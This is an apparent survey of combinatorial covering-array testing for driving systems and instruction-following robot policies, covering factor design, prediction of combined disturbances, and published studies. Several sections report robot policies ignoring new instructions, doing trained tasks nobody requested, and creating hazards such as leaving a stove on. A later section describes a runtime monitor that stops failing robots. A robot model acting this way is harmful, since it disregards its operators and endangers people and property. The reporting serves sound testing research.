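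The two results are compatible because they use different standards. The strength-three array had to produce each type of crash only once, and its thousands of tests gave it many chances to include a suitable four-way combination. The standard in the 2021 analysis was whether a combination makes a crash likely. A tester who wants to be certain of finding such a four-way combination needs an array of strength four or more. The 2023 paper still describes the strength needed for driving functions as an open question.

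Simple geometry may explain the higher number. Suppose a car starts 50 metres from a crossing point and drives at 10 metres per second, while a pedestrian starts five metres from the same point and walks at one metre per second. Both arrive after five seconds and collide if neither reacts, but a large enough change to any one of the four values prevents the collision. Knowing two or three of the values is therefore not enough to determine whether they collide. With five levels for each factor, a strength-four array would need at least 625 tests and could still miss a collision that occurs at values between those levels.

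This kind of interaction comes from the physics of the scene, so it would arise with any controller that reacts too late. In an ordinary program, a tester can often divide a numeric input into a few ranges, but when timing and distance matter, those ranges depend on the other factors.

### Counting combinations for a neural network

With neural networks, testers also had to decide which combinations to count. They can measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests have run, but that measure does not apply to many learned components. NIST therefore argues that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether an autonomous system has been tested enough.

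ComOpT's tables of pairs came from projection coverage, a measure that Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proposed in 2018 for systems with machine-learned parts. Li and colleagues also reused that work's method for proposing the next test. "Projection" means considering only k factors at a time. In the small driving example, a test set with two images, one for each of the first two rows, would fill six of the 20 cells, giving a two-way coverage of 30%. The same count can show which scenes are missing from a collection of perception data. It does not show whether a network fails in the missing cells, and the choice of k relies on the untested assumption that failures depend on only a few factors.

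In 2021, Chandrasekaran, Lei, Kacker and Kuhn used combinatorial testing on a small set of driving images, applying two-way combinations of common changes such as blur, brightness and rotation. Tests designed to cover only pairs of changes cannot establish whether a third change would cause new failures.

DeepCT, proposed in 2018, instead counts combinations inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. According to *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and colleagues, 2026), DeepCT tries to cover as many combinations of neuron activations within a layer as possible. If a tester counts each neuron as either active or inactive, a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs of neurons, each with four possible combinations of states, for a total of 19,800.

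This replaces the few-factor premise with the premise that unusual combinations of activations lead to failures. Even a strong result for neurons would not show how many conditions in a scene have to coincide for a failure to occur. Arif and colleagues cite later work that weakened the general idea of neuron coverage by showing that higher coverage does not necessarily go with finding more errors, and that maximising it often produces unnatural inputs. CIT4DNN, from 2024, instead built combinations from the internal variables of a model trained to represent the input data. It generates rare and varied inputs, but a person may not be able to describe what has changed in them, as one can with dim light or a blurred camera.

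### Predicting combined disturbances from pairs

Arif and colleagues tested the premise with a tool called TestifAI, which applies disturbances to the inputs of a classifier, a network that assigns each input to a category. Each disturbance has six severity levels, with zero meaning that it is absent. Each test measures the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under one combination of severities. The tool runs every test with at most two disturbances and uses them to predict the results of tests with three or four.

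For three disturbances there are 6³ = 216 tests: one undisturbed, 15 with a single disturbance, 75 with two and 125 with all three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two disturbances and predicts the results of the other 125. This is the design described earlier that changes at most two settings from the default, which is larger than a covering array.

If disturbances act independently, a simple product is enough. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 under blur alone, 0.8 under a change of scale and 0.7 under a change of contrast. The prediction for all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. To check for independence, Arif and colleagues propose comparing the measured results for pairs with the products, using the statistic

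χ² = Σ (r̂ − r)² / (r(1 − r)/N),

where r is the predicted accuracy, r̂ is the measured accuracy and N is the number of inputs. Each term expresses the gap between the two relative to the variation that chance would produce. A large total means that the disturbances interact.

The product rule works as stated only if the undisturbed network is nearly perfect. One of the models, an object detector for driving images, had an undisturbed accuracy of 82.2%. Two harmless disturbances would each leave it at 82.2%, yet the product rule would predict 67.6% for the pair. Dividing each accuracy by the undisturbed accuracy, multiplying the results, and then multiplying by the undisturbed accuracy removes this error. The same correction would apply to a robot policy that sometimes fails in an ordinary kitchen.

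Disturbances that act independently in pairs may also not do so in threes. The earlier robot that failed only under dim light, a distractor and a paraphrase together would succeed in every test with one or two disturbances, so the product would wrongly predict success for all three. Arif and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in realistic settings, but they advise running a few tests with three disturbances where a tester suspects a three-way interaction.

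For the actual predictions they used a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees and can learn interactions from the pairs. They tested it on five tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs, detecting objects in driving images and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They also ran every combination to check each prediction against the true accuracy.

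More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, but this overstates how well the method predicts new tests, because 91 of the 216 tests were in the forest's training data. A harder check is the 27 tests with all three disturbances at severity three or above, none of which the forest had seen. The error in average accuracy on these tests was at most 0.109 for any of the five tasks. With four disturbances there are 1,296 tests, of which 171 involve at most two disturbances, and the errors were similar or smaller. The method cut the number of network runs by roughly 60% to 80%.

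Arif and colleagues tested the premise more systematically than the other studies here, and their results support a version of it. For these classifiers, accuracy under three or four disturbances was largely predictable from accuracy under one or two. The errors were larger and more variable on two of the five tasks, and the effect of combined disturbances became harder to predict as their severity increased. Some severe combinations damaged the input so much that a person could not recognise it either. Arif and colleagues therefore added an image quality estimate that testers can use to exclude such cases, though images with the same score could be recognisable or not.

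A prediction of average accuracy also gives less information than a covering array is meant to provide. If the forest correctly predicts 70% accuracy on 1,000 images, it does not identify the 300 that the network gets wrong, and the network may have classified some of those correctly under each disturbance alone and under every pair.

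## How can scenes, objects, instructions and robot state be written as factors?

Testers of automatic braking could take their factors from published crash-test protocols. Robot manipulation has no agreed list of factors, so a tester has to start from the policy's inputs, which are camera images of a scene and its objects, an instruction, and readings of the robot's state. Two testers who divide the same disturbances into factors differently can get different coverage guarantees.

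### Two ways to divide the same disturbances

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about photographs by disturbing both the image and the question. It uses five kinds of image disturbance (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and five kinds of text disturbance, such as typing errors and characters misread by text scanners. Each kind comes in four strengths, which gives 20 versions of the image and 20 of the question.

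Pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations if the tester treats the image version and the question version as two factors with 20 levels each. It needs only 25 rows if the kind and strength of the image disturbance and the kind and strength of the text disturbance are four separate factors. That is the minimum, because the image and text kinds alone form 25 pairs and each row covers only one of them.

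The 25-row table guarantees much less than the 400-row table. In one of Wan and Wang's cases, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was perturbed, with the weakest blur, or only the question, with scanner errors at the second strength. With both, it answered "Brown". With two factors, this failure has order two, so the 400 rows must include it. With four factors, it has order four, because it depends on both kinds and both strengths. The 25-row table combines blur with scanner errors only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength, and only four of those 16 produced a wrong answer. Testing each pair of kinds at full strength would also have missed the failure, since the model passed all 25 of those tests.

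The order of a failure therefore depends on the factor list as well as on the policy. Anyone who claims that a policy's failures involve only two or three factors has to say what counts as one factor.

### Images

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the simulated LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions, including the camera. They moved the camera back to between 1.01 and 2.00 times its usual distance, moved it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or left it in place and turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. A tester could treat these as three separate factors. A single factor with the levels "usual", "distant", "moved round" and "turned" takes fewer rows, but no row would have a camera that is both distant and turned.

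Lighting also splits into parts: the colour of the light, its direction, the strength of highlights on shiny objects, and whether objects cast shadows. Shadows have two natural levels, on and off, but for each of the others the tester has to choose a few values from a range.

If a tester picks camera distances of 1.00, 1.33, 1.67 and 2.00 times the usual one, a policy that fails only between 1.4 and 1.6 passes at all four. To be certain of catching a band of failures 0.1 wide, the tester needs a value at every 0.1, or 11 levels, and two factors with 11 levels each have 121 pairs of values. Drawing a random value within each quarter of the range, as the driving tool ComOpT did with rain and fog, spreads the tests over more values, but two rows with the same level then test different conditions.

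For a continuous factor, such as camera or table position, the measured loss of performance also depends on the range of values tested. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, which introduces a set of simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors. With the same number of levels, a wider range exposes more distant failures but leaves larger gaps between levels.

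In Wan and Wang's study, passing a test at the strongest level did not guarantee that weaker levels were safe, partly because they generated each strength separately. A stronger typing error could fall on a different letter, and brightness could go up at one level and down at another. Some levels also left the input unchanged, for example when the program that inserts errors selected no word in a short question. Of the 661,500 inputs they listed for each model, only 384,069 were distinct.

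Textures have no order. Fei and colleagues drew on 950 of them, and a tester who uses four can claim to have covered only those four. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for two-armed robots, instead varied how metallic the table's surface is, from 0 to 0.8, and how rough it is, from 0.05 to 0.95. Properties like these can serve as factors with levels.

In a real laboratory, somebody has to build each level by hand. Xie and colleagues used bright lamps with coloured filters, covered the work surface and the wall behind it with patterned paper, and turned the robot's head to move its camera. They used paper because earlier researchers had tested robots on new kitchen counters, which differed in height as well as appearance, so nobody could tell which difference had caused a failure.

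Camera noise has a type and a strength. Fei and colleagues used motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass, each at five strengths. Li and colleagues simulated a shaking camera by shifting each frame randomly by up to five pixels. A level such as "shaking" is a rule for generating images, so the policy sees different images in two rollouts of the same row.

### Objects

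An object's factors are its identity, position and orientation. In simulation, the tester can set the position exactly. Xie and colleagues note that this is hard with real objects, so they randomised the starting position in every episode. For a laboratory tester, a level such as "left of the stove" refers to an area of the counter rather than an exact position.

Clutter doesn't fit a table with a fixed number of columns, because the number of objects varies. Recording an identity and a position for each of up to 15 distractors takes 30 columns, and a scene with six distractors leaves 18 of them empty. The tests must include every pair of levels from those columns, so they would mostly cover combinations of distractors.

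Li and colleagues describe the obstacles as a group, using a few numbers. They draw between 6 and 15 obstacles, 30% short (such as staplers) and 70% tall (such as bottles), and place them at least 5 cm apart in the space through which the arm moves in a successful demonstration. A tester could turn this into three factors: how many objects there are, how many are tall, and whether they stand in the arm's path or only in view. The last matters because an object that is only in view can confuse the policy, while one in the path can also be knocked over. The drawback is that one level, such as "ten objects", stands for a very large number of arrangements, and each row tests only one.

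### Instructions

*OGAM* treats the parts of an instruction as factors. It filled templates such as "put the (object) on the (destination)" and "open the (object)" with the objects in one simulated kitchen, which gave 234 instructions. Pairwise coverage reduced these to 90, of which 87 were new and three were existing benchmark tasks. The saving is modest, probably because every pairing of object and destination needs its own instruction, however few actions there are.

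Rewordings that keep an instruction's meaning are harder to tabulate, because a speaker can always add a clause, change a word or start the sentence differently. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) gives five rewordings of an instruction to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate. One only replaces the verbs with "retrieve" and "settle", while another describes the bowl and adds that "its new spot is on the plate". For each of 40 tasks, a language model wrote ten candidates of each of five kinds, and a second model and a similarity score removed those that had changed the meaning. The number ten was a choice, since wording has no complete list of levels.

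Testers use types of rewording instead. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of the action and the name of the object independently. *OGAM* took 13 types from it, three that rename the object and ten that rephrase the action. Each type still includes an open-ended set of sentences, and each row contains only one sentence from it.

How the tester builds the rewordings also affects the result. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared open robot policies on both test sets and found that OpenPI, which had the best average on LIBERO-Plus, came fourth on LIBERO-Para. The LIBERO-Plus average also covers cameras, lighting and other disturbances, so part of the gap comes from comparing vision with language. But LIBERO-Plus has its own reworded instructions, and according to the paper, a single score for language robustness would depend substantially on which set produced it.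 Kim and colleagues found that paraphrases lowered success by 22 to 52 percentage points across seven VLA configurations, mainly because of changes to the object's name, which is a good reason to give that name its own column.

Paraphrasing an instruction doesn't change the goal, so a policy that ignores instructions can pass every paraphrase test. Fei and colleagues found signs of this in OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, which did about as well on one group of LIBERO tasks with an empty instruction as with the real one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one rollout, the instruction named the butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as in the original task. A factor list therefore needs at least one factor that changes what the robot should do.

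### Robot state and timing

A tester can fully choose only the robot's starting state. Fei and colleagues shifted the arm's initial joint positions by 0.1 to 0.5. An arm with seven joints could take up seven columns, one for each joint. Using the size of the shift as one factor and drawing its direction at random takes only one column, but the array then doesn't cover directions.

An array of starting states covers only the first moment of each rollout. In *OGAM*'s tests, OpenVLA chose an action every 0.1 seconds for up to 20 seconds. It could therefore act on 200 successive images, and its own actions had affected all but the first. If the robot knocks the mug over while reaching for it, the policy has to deal with a mug on its side under a half-closed gripper, and no row of the array contains that scene. The tester cannot add it as a level, because the policy's behaviour determines whether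 it occurs. Whether the fingers meet the handle or the rim is also a result of the rollout. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) adds that the instruction changes which situations the robot meets and which actions it needs, and therefore treats this change as a separate source of failure from a new combination of words.

Ordinary software has this problem when its response depends on what happened earlier. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker) gives the example of a file program with four settings, each with two possible values, and six tests that cover every pair of values. The program fails if one test writes from the beginning of the file until it is full and the next tries to continue from the end. The six tests miss this fault in their listed order but expose it if the third and fourth are swapped.

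They also prove that a series of tests contains every ordered sequence of s combinations, each of t factors, if and only if it consists of at least s consecutive covering arrays of strength t. Running a pairwise array twice therefore covers every pair followed by every pair. This could help when a robot does several tasks in the same kitchen without anyone tidying up in between. It does not help within a rollout, because the tester doesn't choose the next image.

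A tester can still schedule events from outside, such as a bumped camera or a moved cup. Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, made the moment of such a change into a factor. The tests build on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot follows five instructions in a row, and use six moments:

| Moment | When the change occurs |
|---|---|
| Start | the instruction begins |
| Approach | the gripper has covered a quarter of the distance to the object |
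| Pre-grasp | the gripper comes within 6 cm of the object |
| Contact | the robot first touches the object |
| Transport | the robot has lifted the object more than 3 cm |
| Place | the held object comes within 6 cm of its destination |

An advantage of defining the levels by events rather than in seconds is that "pre-grasp" means the same thing for a fast policy and a slow one.

Pakdamansavoji tested whether the timing of a change matters by running each case three times, with identical actions up to the start of the affected instruction. One run had no change, another had the change from the start of the instruction, and the third introduced it while the robot was moving, usually at pre-grasp. Ten policies were each tested on 1,526 cases. Changes to what the robot sees, such as noise or new lighting, reduced performance by 5.4 percentage points less when they were introduced mid-motion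 than when they were present from the start of the instruction. Timing made no detectable difference for changes that moved an object, blocked the path or disturbed the robot itself.

The benefit disappeared for all ten policies when the arm and the policy's memory were reset to the start of the instruction with the change still in place, probably because a robot partway through the motion has less left to do with a bad view. Changes to the instruction may do more harm mid-motion. In a smaller exploratory set, a new goal reduced performance by 9.4 points more mid-motion than at the start. An array that applies every disturbance before the first action would therefore overstate the harm of a late change in lighting and understate the harm of a late change of goal.

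The change also stayed in place afterwards. When a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, its success rate on the next instruction was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points lower with the change.

Unlike a lighting change, an event planned as a state factor may never happen. Across the ten policies, only 45% to 81% of the planned changes to the scene or the camera took place. The rest did not, because the robot had already failed or no valid change was possible. A test in which a block slips from the gripper requires the gripper to be holding one, which it was in only 11 to 26 of 49 cases per policy. A tester therefore has to count coverage of state factors after the rollouts, from the events that occurred.

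### Constraints

Constraints exclude some combinations because they are physically impossible. For example, nobody can move the target across the table while the robot is holding it. Pakdamansavoji varied when each of four changes happened, and used 21 of the 24 combinations that six possible moments would make. Other excluded combinations are meaningless, such as fog of strength three when the noise type is "none".

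Combinations of factors can also make a test's pass/fail result invalid. If an instruction refers to the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl must stay next to the box when it is moved. If a paraphrase calls the mug a "cup", a second cup among the distractors makes the instruction ambiguous. In CALVIN, moving a block by 6 cm can register as a completed push before the robot has done anything, so Pakdamansavoji updated the simulator's record of where the block started.

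Testers write the rules into the array's definition. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives the example CA(9; 2, IPM(3²2², R = {r₁})), an array of nine rows that covers all permitted pairs of levels from two three-level and two two-level factors under one rule, r₁.

Some impossible instructions should be kept out of the rules because they test whether the robot fails safely. A language model labeled 24 of *OGAM*'s 87 instructions as feasible, 62 as infeasible and one as hazardous, and human reviewers checked the labels. But a row that combines an infeasible instruction with dim light can't show whether the robot can work in dim light. This problem is called masking, and putting the impossible instructions in a separate table avoids it.

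Rules can exclude too much or too little, so a person should check a sample of cases. One of CALVIN-MAX's developers reviewed 400 accepted cases without seeing the outcomes and judged 398 feasible and two unclear.

### Published test sets as factor lists

LIBERO-Plus offers seven ready-made factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's initial state, the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Each of its 10,030 tasks varies only one factor, so the set covers individual levels well but doesn't test any pairs of disturbances from different factors. A tester could reuse its parameters and combine them in a covering array.

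The benchmark's five difficulty levels are less suitable as factors. Fei and colleagues assigned them by counting how many of four policies succeeded at a task, from all four at level one to none at level five. A tester cannot directly set how many policies will succeed, and the levels would change with a different group of policies.

LIBERO-Para's 13 paraphrase types can be written as one factor or two. *OGAM* applied one type at a time to each of ten tasks, which gave 130 instructions, none with both a rephrased action and a renamed object. Separate action and object factors allow both changes in one instruction. With the original wording as an extra level in each, the action factor has 11 levels and the object factor has four, which make 44 pairs. The ten action types fall into lexical changes (different words), structural changes (a different sentence structure) and pragmatic changes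 (a different way of making the request). Using these three groups and the original wording as the action levels cuts the pairs to 16, though a row then tests just one type from its group.

### Twelve factors for one kitchen

The list below is for the task of putting an object in the sink. The camera and arm values lie within LIBERO-Plus's ranges, the brightness and clutter values come from RoboPRO, and the moments come from CALVIN-MAX. The first level of each factor is the undisturbed one.

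| Input | Factor | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Camera distance | usual | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| Image | Camera angle around the scene | usual | 15° | 45° | 75° |
| Image | Brightness | usual | 0.4 times | 0.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Image | Counter surface | usual | plain white | wood | patterned |
| Image | Camera noise, at one medium strength | none | motion blur | Gaussian blur | fog |
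| Object | Object to move | mug | bowl | pan | sponge |
| Object | Its position | usual | 6 cm to the left | 12 cm to the left | 18 cm to the left |
| Object | Extra objects on the counter | 0 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Instruction | Wording of the action | "put the mug in the sink" | other verb: "set the mug in the sink" | other order: "into the sink goes the mug" | indirect: "the mug should be in the sink" |
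| Instruction | Name of the object | "the mug" | synonym: "the cup" | by use: "the thing for coffee" | with detail: "the mug my sister gave me" |
| State | Shift in the arm's starting joint positions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| State | Moment at which someone knocks the camera | never | approach | pre-grasp | transport |

The mug, bowl, pan and sponge all stand on the counter in every rollout, so a policy that always reaches for the mug fails whenever the instruction names something else. Noise has a single strength and the knocked camera has a "never" level, which avoids two of the constraints above. The tester still has to exclude other cups from the extra objects and check that the target is still visible from 75° with 15 of them in front of it. If the robot never lifts the object, the knock during transport does not happen and the pairs that include it stay uncovered. The list allows 4¹²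 = 16,777,216 rollouts but only 66 × 16 = 1,056 pairs of levels, which a few dozen rollouts can cover.

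## What have covering-array tests of robot policies found so far?

As of October 2026, only two published studies appear to have applied covering arrays to robot policies that follow instructions. *Validating Generalist Robots with Situation Calculus and STL Falsification* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) generated household tasks and the kitchen's starting state for each one. *OGAM* generated instructions for a single kitchen scene.

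The two studies are not independent, because Changwen Li, Rongjie Yan and Chih-Hong Cheng worked on both. Li and Cheng had earlier helped build the driving tool ComOpT, and both studies keep its approach of building an abstract table first and then turning each row into a simulation.

Other groups choose their tests differently. *VLATest* (2025) generates scenes by fuzzing, which means producing many random variations of an input, and *FATE-VLA* (2026) aims its tests at likely failures. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* uses an orthogonal array, but to choose a policy's training tasks.

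### A kitchen written as logic

Li and colleagues explain their method with four objects (bread, a plate, a microwave and a table) and four operations: putting one object in or on another, opening a door, closing a door and turning on an appliance. Combining these freely produces many tasks that no robot could do, such as putting the plate on the bread, or closing the microwave and then putting the plate inside. To exclude these tasks, the researchers wrote the kitchen's rules in situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world.

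Some facts in this kitchen never change. The bread can go on the plate, on the table or in the microwave, the plate can go on the table or in the microwave, and only the microwave has a door. Other facts change as the robot works, such as where each object is and whether the door is open. Every operation has conditions and effects. For example, the robot can turn on the microwave only if the door is closed, everything inside is safe to heat and at least one thing inside needs heating. The rules also cover indirect effects, so if the robot puts the plate in the microwave with the bread on it, the bread is in the microwave too.

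A program can then work backwards from the end of a task to the starting states that allow it. It looks for the task's weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true at the start for the robot to be able to finish. For a task with two steps, τ₁ and then τ₂, the rule is

WP(φ, [τ₁; τ₂]) = WP(WP(φ, τ₂), τ₁),

where φ is whatever must hold at the end. The program works out what the second step needs, and then what must be true before the first step for that to come about.

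To close the microwave door, the robot needs the door open and the microwave idle. In "open the microwave, then close it", the first step leaves the door open, so the task is achievable whenever the door starts closed and the microwave starts idle. In "open the microwave, then open it again", the second step needs a closed door, but the first step leaves it open. No starting state works, so the program drops the task.

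The covering array has two groups of factors. One describes the starting state, with a column for each fact that can change. The other describes the task as a sequence of grammar choices, starting with the operation, then the object to move, then the destination. "Put the bread on the table" takes three choices, and the syntax depth is the maximum number of choices. The weakest preconditions become constraints between the two groups, so every row pairs a task with a starting state from which the robot can complete it.

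Li and colleagues illustrate this with a version that has only the "put" operation. Each test consists of an object, its starting place and its destination, and eight combinations are valid. They give three tests that together cover each individual value. The last column shows a set that covers every valid pair.

| Object | From | To | Strength one | Strength two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | plate | microwave | | yes |
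| bread | plate | table | yes | yes |
| bread | microwave | plate | yes | yes |
| bread | microwave | table | | |
| bread | table | plate | | yes |
| bread | table | microwave | | |
| plate | microwave | table | | yes |
| plate | table | microwave | yes | yes |

A strength-two array saves only two of the eight tests. Only the bread can go on the plate or come off it, so each of the four moves that do this is the only test with its pair of starting place and destination. Both of the plate's own moves are necessary for a similar reason. The pairs in the other two tests all occur elsewhere in the table, so a tester could leave those tests out. One of them moves the bread from the table to the microwave, which is probably the most ordinary request on the list.

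### The counts at depth ten

For their experiments, Li and colleagues extended the model to eight objects. They counted the tasks at four syntax depths and used a greedy method to build the covering arrays.

| Number of | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical tasks | 27 | 63 | 583 | 4,279 |
| Achievable tasks | 25 | 25 | 277 | 345 |
| Tasks with starting states | 25 | 25 | 523 | 773 |
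| Rows at strength one | 9 | 9 | 23 | 26 |
| Rows at strength two | 25 | 25 | 171 | 224 |
| Rows at strength three | 25 | 25 | 407 | 637 |

At depth ten, the logic rules out 92% of the grammatical tasks. The remaining 345 tasks give 773 configurations, because the robot can start some tasks from several states. Covering all pairs takes 224 rows, or 29% of the configurations, and covering all three-way combinations takes 82%.

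These savings are smaller than in the twelve-factor kitchen, where a few dozen rollouts could cover every pair among almost 17 million combinations. There, almost any level can go with any other, so each row covers many pairs. Here, the choice of object limits the starting place and the destination, and many pairs occur in only one or two valid rows. A tester who builds tasks from grammar and physical rules can therefore expect much larger arrays than the number of factors suggests.

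### 22 failures in 25 configurations

Each row also has its own pass-or-fail check. The rules determine what state the kitchen should be in after each operation, and the researchers translate that state into measurements in the simulator. For example, a door counts as open if its angle exceeds 80 degrees, and an object counts as on another if their surfaces are within 1 cm. The robot passes if the kitchen reaches each expected state in order and within a time limit. The researchers write this check in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a notation for conditions on measurements over time, which gives a robustness score like the one in the driving tests.

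The check covers the whole kitchen, so a robot fails if it puts an apple in the drawer but knocks the bread off its plate on the way. It also fails if it opens the microwave door to only 70 degrees, though many people would call that open.

Li and colleagues tested NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy on a humanoid robot in the RoboCasa kitchen simulator. They considered such robots to be at an early stage, so they stopped at depth four and ran all 25 configurations. For each configuration, an optimiser could try up to five concrete scenes to find a failure. GR00T passed three configurations and failed the other 22 in the first iteration. In one failure it did not pick up an apple that belonged in the drawer, and in another it did not open the microwave.

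The experiment shows that the method can generate valid tasks and detect failures in them, but none of the smaller arrays was run on the robot. At depth four, the strength-two and strength-three arrays contain all 25 configurations, and only the sizes of the depth-ten arrays are given. Even the nine-row array would have found a failure whichever configurations it contained, because any four of the 25 include at least one.

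It is also unclear why GR00T failed so often, because Li and colleagues give no results for tasks that the policy handles well under the same check. The failures could come from particular combinations of task and starting state, a general weakness at grasping and opening things, or a strict check.

### What four policies did with 87 new instructions

The second study made that comparison with OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, the part of LIBERO in which one kitchen supports ten tasks. All four policies completed all ten original tasks. With paraphrased versions of the same tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 63 of 130 rollouts (48%), UniVLA in 105 (81%), OpenVLA-OFT in 115 (88%) and π0.5 in 119 (92%).

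The pairwise reduction described earlier cut 234 candidate instructions to 90, of which 87 were new. Each of the four policies tried all 87 in the same kitchen, with the objects in the same places. None followed any of them, including the 24 that a language model had labelled feasible.

*OGAM* reports in more detail what OpenVLA did instead. Reviewers watched the rollouts and tagged the behaviour, and one rollout could receive several tags.

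| Label of the instruction | Instructions | Followed | Did or attempted a trained task | Handled an object the instruction did not name | Caused a hazard | Froze or stayed idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 24 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Infeasible | 62 | 0 | 26 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Hazardous | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 43 of the 87 rollouts, OpenVLA carried out or visibly attempted one of its training tasks. For example, whatever the instruction asked it to do with the plate, the robot tended to handle the bowl, as it does in the trained task "put the bowl on the plate".

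In thirteen rollouts, the robot created a hazard that the instruction had not asked for. It tipped over the wine bottle three times while trying to grasp it, squeezed the cream cheese between the plate and the stove, and dropped a bowl from a height. When told to put the rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended. A success rate alone would not distinguish these rollouts from ones in which the robot stood still.

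The researchers also used the failures to look for a warning signal. At each step, they measured how strongly each part of the camera image influenced the next action and summed that influence for each object. A monitor compares this pattern with that of a successful rollout, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ too much for three seconds. On the paraphrased tasks, it stopped 87% to 100% of failed rollouts, depending on the policy, and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful ones. Half of the stops came within the first 5 to 12 seconds of a 20-second rollout.

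The 87 new instructions had no successful rollouts for comparison. The monitor correctly rejected all of OpenVLA's attempts, none of which had followed the instruction. A monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would have got the same result, so these tests can't show whether this one would allow an attempt that was correctly following a new instruction.

### Deciding what the robot should have done

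Each original LIBERO task has a goal predicate, a rule such as "the bowl is on the plate" that the simulator can check automatically, but a generated instruction has no such rule. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides whether a test passed. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision Language Action Enabled Robots* (2026) describes the usual solution, a separate check for every instruction, as complex and hard to generalise. *MANGO* is an attempt to generate these checks automatically.

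Metamorphic testing compares the results of related tests, so it doesn't need a goal predicate to define the right outcome. If a robot puts the mug in the sink when told to "put" it there but not when told to "place" it there, at least one of the two rollouts is wrong. This method misses errors when the robot makes the same mistake both times, as when OpenVLA falls back on tasks it was trained on.

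Li and colleagues solve the problem by deriving both the task and its check from the same rules. But somebody has to write the rules for every object, and the method can only produce tasks that fit them. The check also depends on the rules being right. If they wrongly allow the robot to put a bowl in a drawer that is too shallow for it, the policy will fail because the task is impossible.

Human reviewers labelled *OGAM*'s instructions without seeing the language model's answers, and agreed with the model on 74 of 87 cases (85%). Most of the 13 disagreements were over instructions to put one thing "in" another that is not a container. "Put the cheese in the plate" is impossible if taken literally, but many people would put the cheese on the plate.

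The disagreements don't affect the main result. If all 13 were about whether an instruction was feasible, the number of feasible instructions could be anywhere from 11 to 37, but no policy followed any of the 87. The disagreements matter more for judging what the robot did instead. A robot should fail safely when an instruction is infeasible, and freezing may be a safe failure. OpenVLA froze or stayed idle on six infeasible instructions. The statement in *OGAM* that all 87 cases revealed problematic behaviour may therefore be too strong, although the tags overlap, so the robot may also have done something else in those six rollouts.

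Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, used measurements instead of the reviewer's judgement in the same LIBERO-Goal kitchen. A robot given an impossible instruction should not start, and they counted a rollout as a non-start only if the robot completed no task, touched no object or fixture and moved its hand less than 5 cm. They also evaluated the goal predicates of all ten tasks after every step to detect when the robot completed a task nobody had requested.

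Two versions of GR00T N1.7 did this in 61% to 73% of rollouts when the instruction described an impossible action. None of the six policies Jang and colleagues tested stayed still in any rollout, even when the instruction was empty. These results support the finding that policies substitute trained tasks for the instructed ones, without anyone having to interpret a video. But the method recognises only the ten known tasks, so a tester would still have to write a check for a new feasible instruction, such as putting the wine bottle on the plate.

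### When every feasible row fails

A tester finds the cause of a failure by comparing rows that fail with rows that succeed, as with rollout B in the three-factor kitchen. When every row fails, the tester can't rule out any level or pair, and the simplest explanation is something all the rows share.

All 87 instructions were outside the policies' training, and the comparison tests help narrow down the cause of the failures. All four policies completed the original tasks, so the verbs, objects and destinations in those tasks cannot cause a failure by themselves. Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the failures, since the policies completed 48% to 92% of the paraphrased tasks. The rest of the explanation is mostly new combinations of familiar parts. For example, the policies had learned to put the wine bottle on the rack and the bowl on the plate, but not to put the wine bottle on the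 plate.

A tester could describe that failure as an interaction of order two, triggered by the wine bottle and the plate. But if a policy fails on every untrained combination, the failing pairs are just the pairs missing from the training data, and the tester can learn little from the order of the failure about how the policy combines its inputs.

The policies do respond to the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share the same scene, so the instruction is the only cue to the task. Jang and colleagues cite a test in which OpenVLA-OFT received the instruction for a different trained task and completed that task in 97% of rollouts. The policies seem to use the instruction to choose among the trained tasks, often choosing one of these even when the instruction is new.

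Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found the same pattern without a covering array. They wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for LIBERO kitchens and recorded how often a policy followed the instruction and how often it did the task it had learned in that scene.

| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Completed the trained task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
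| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

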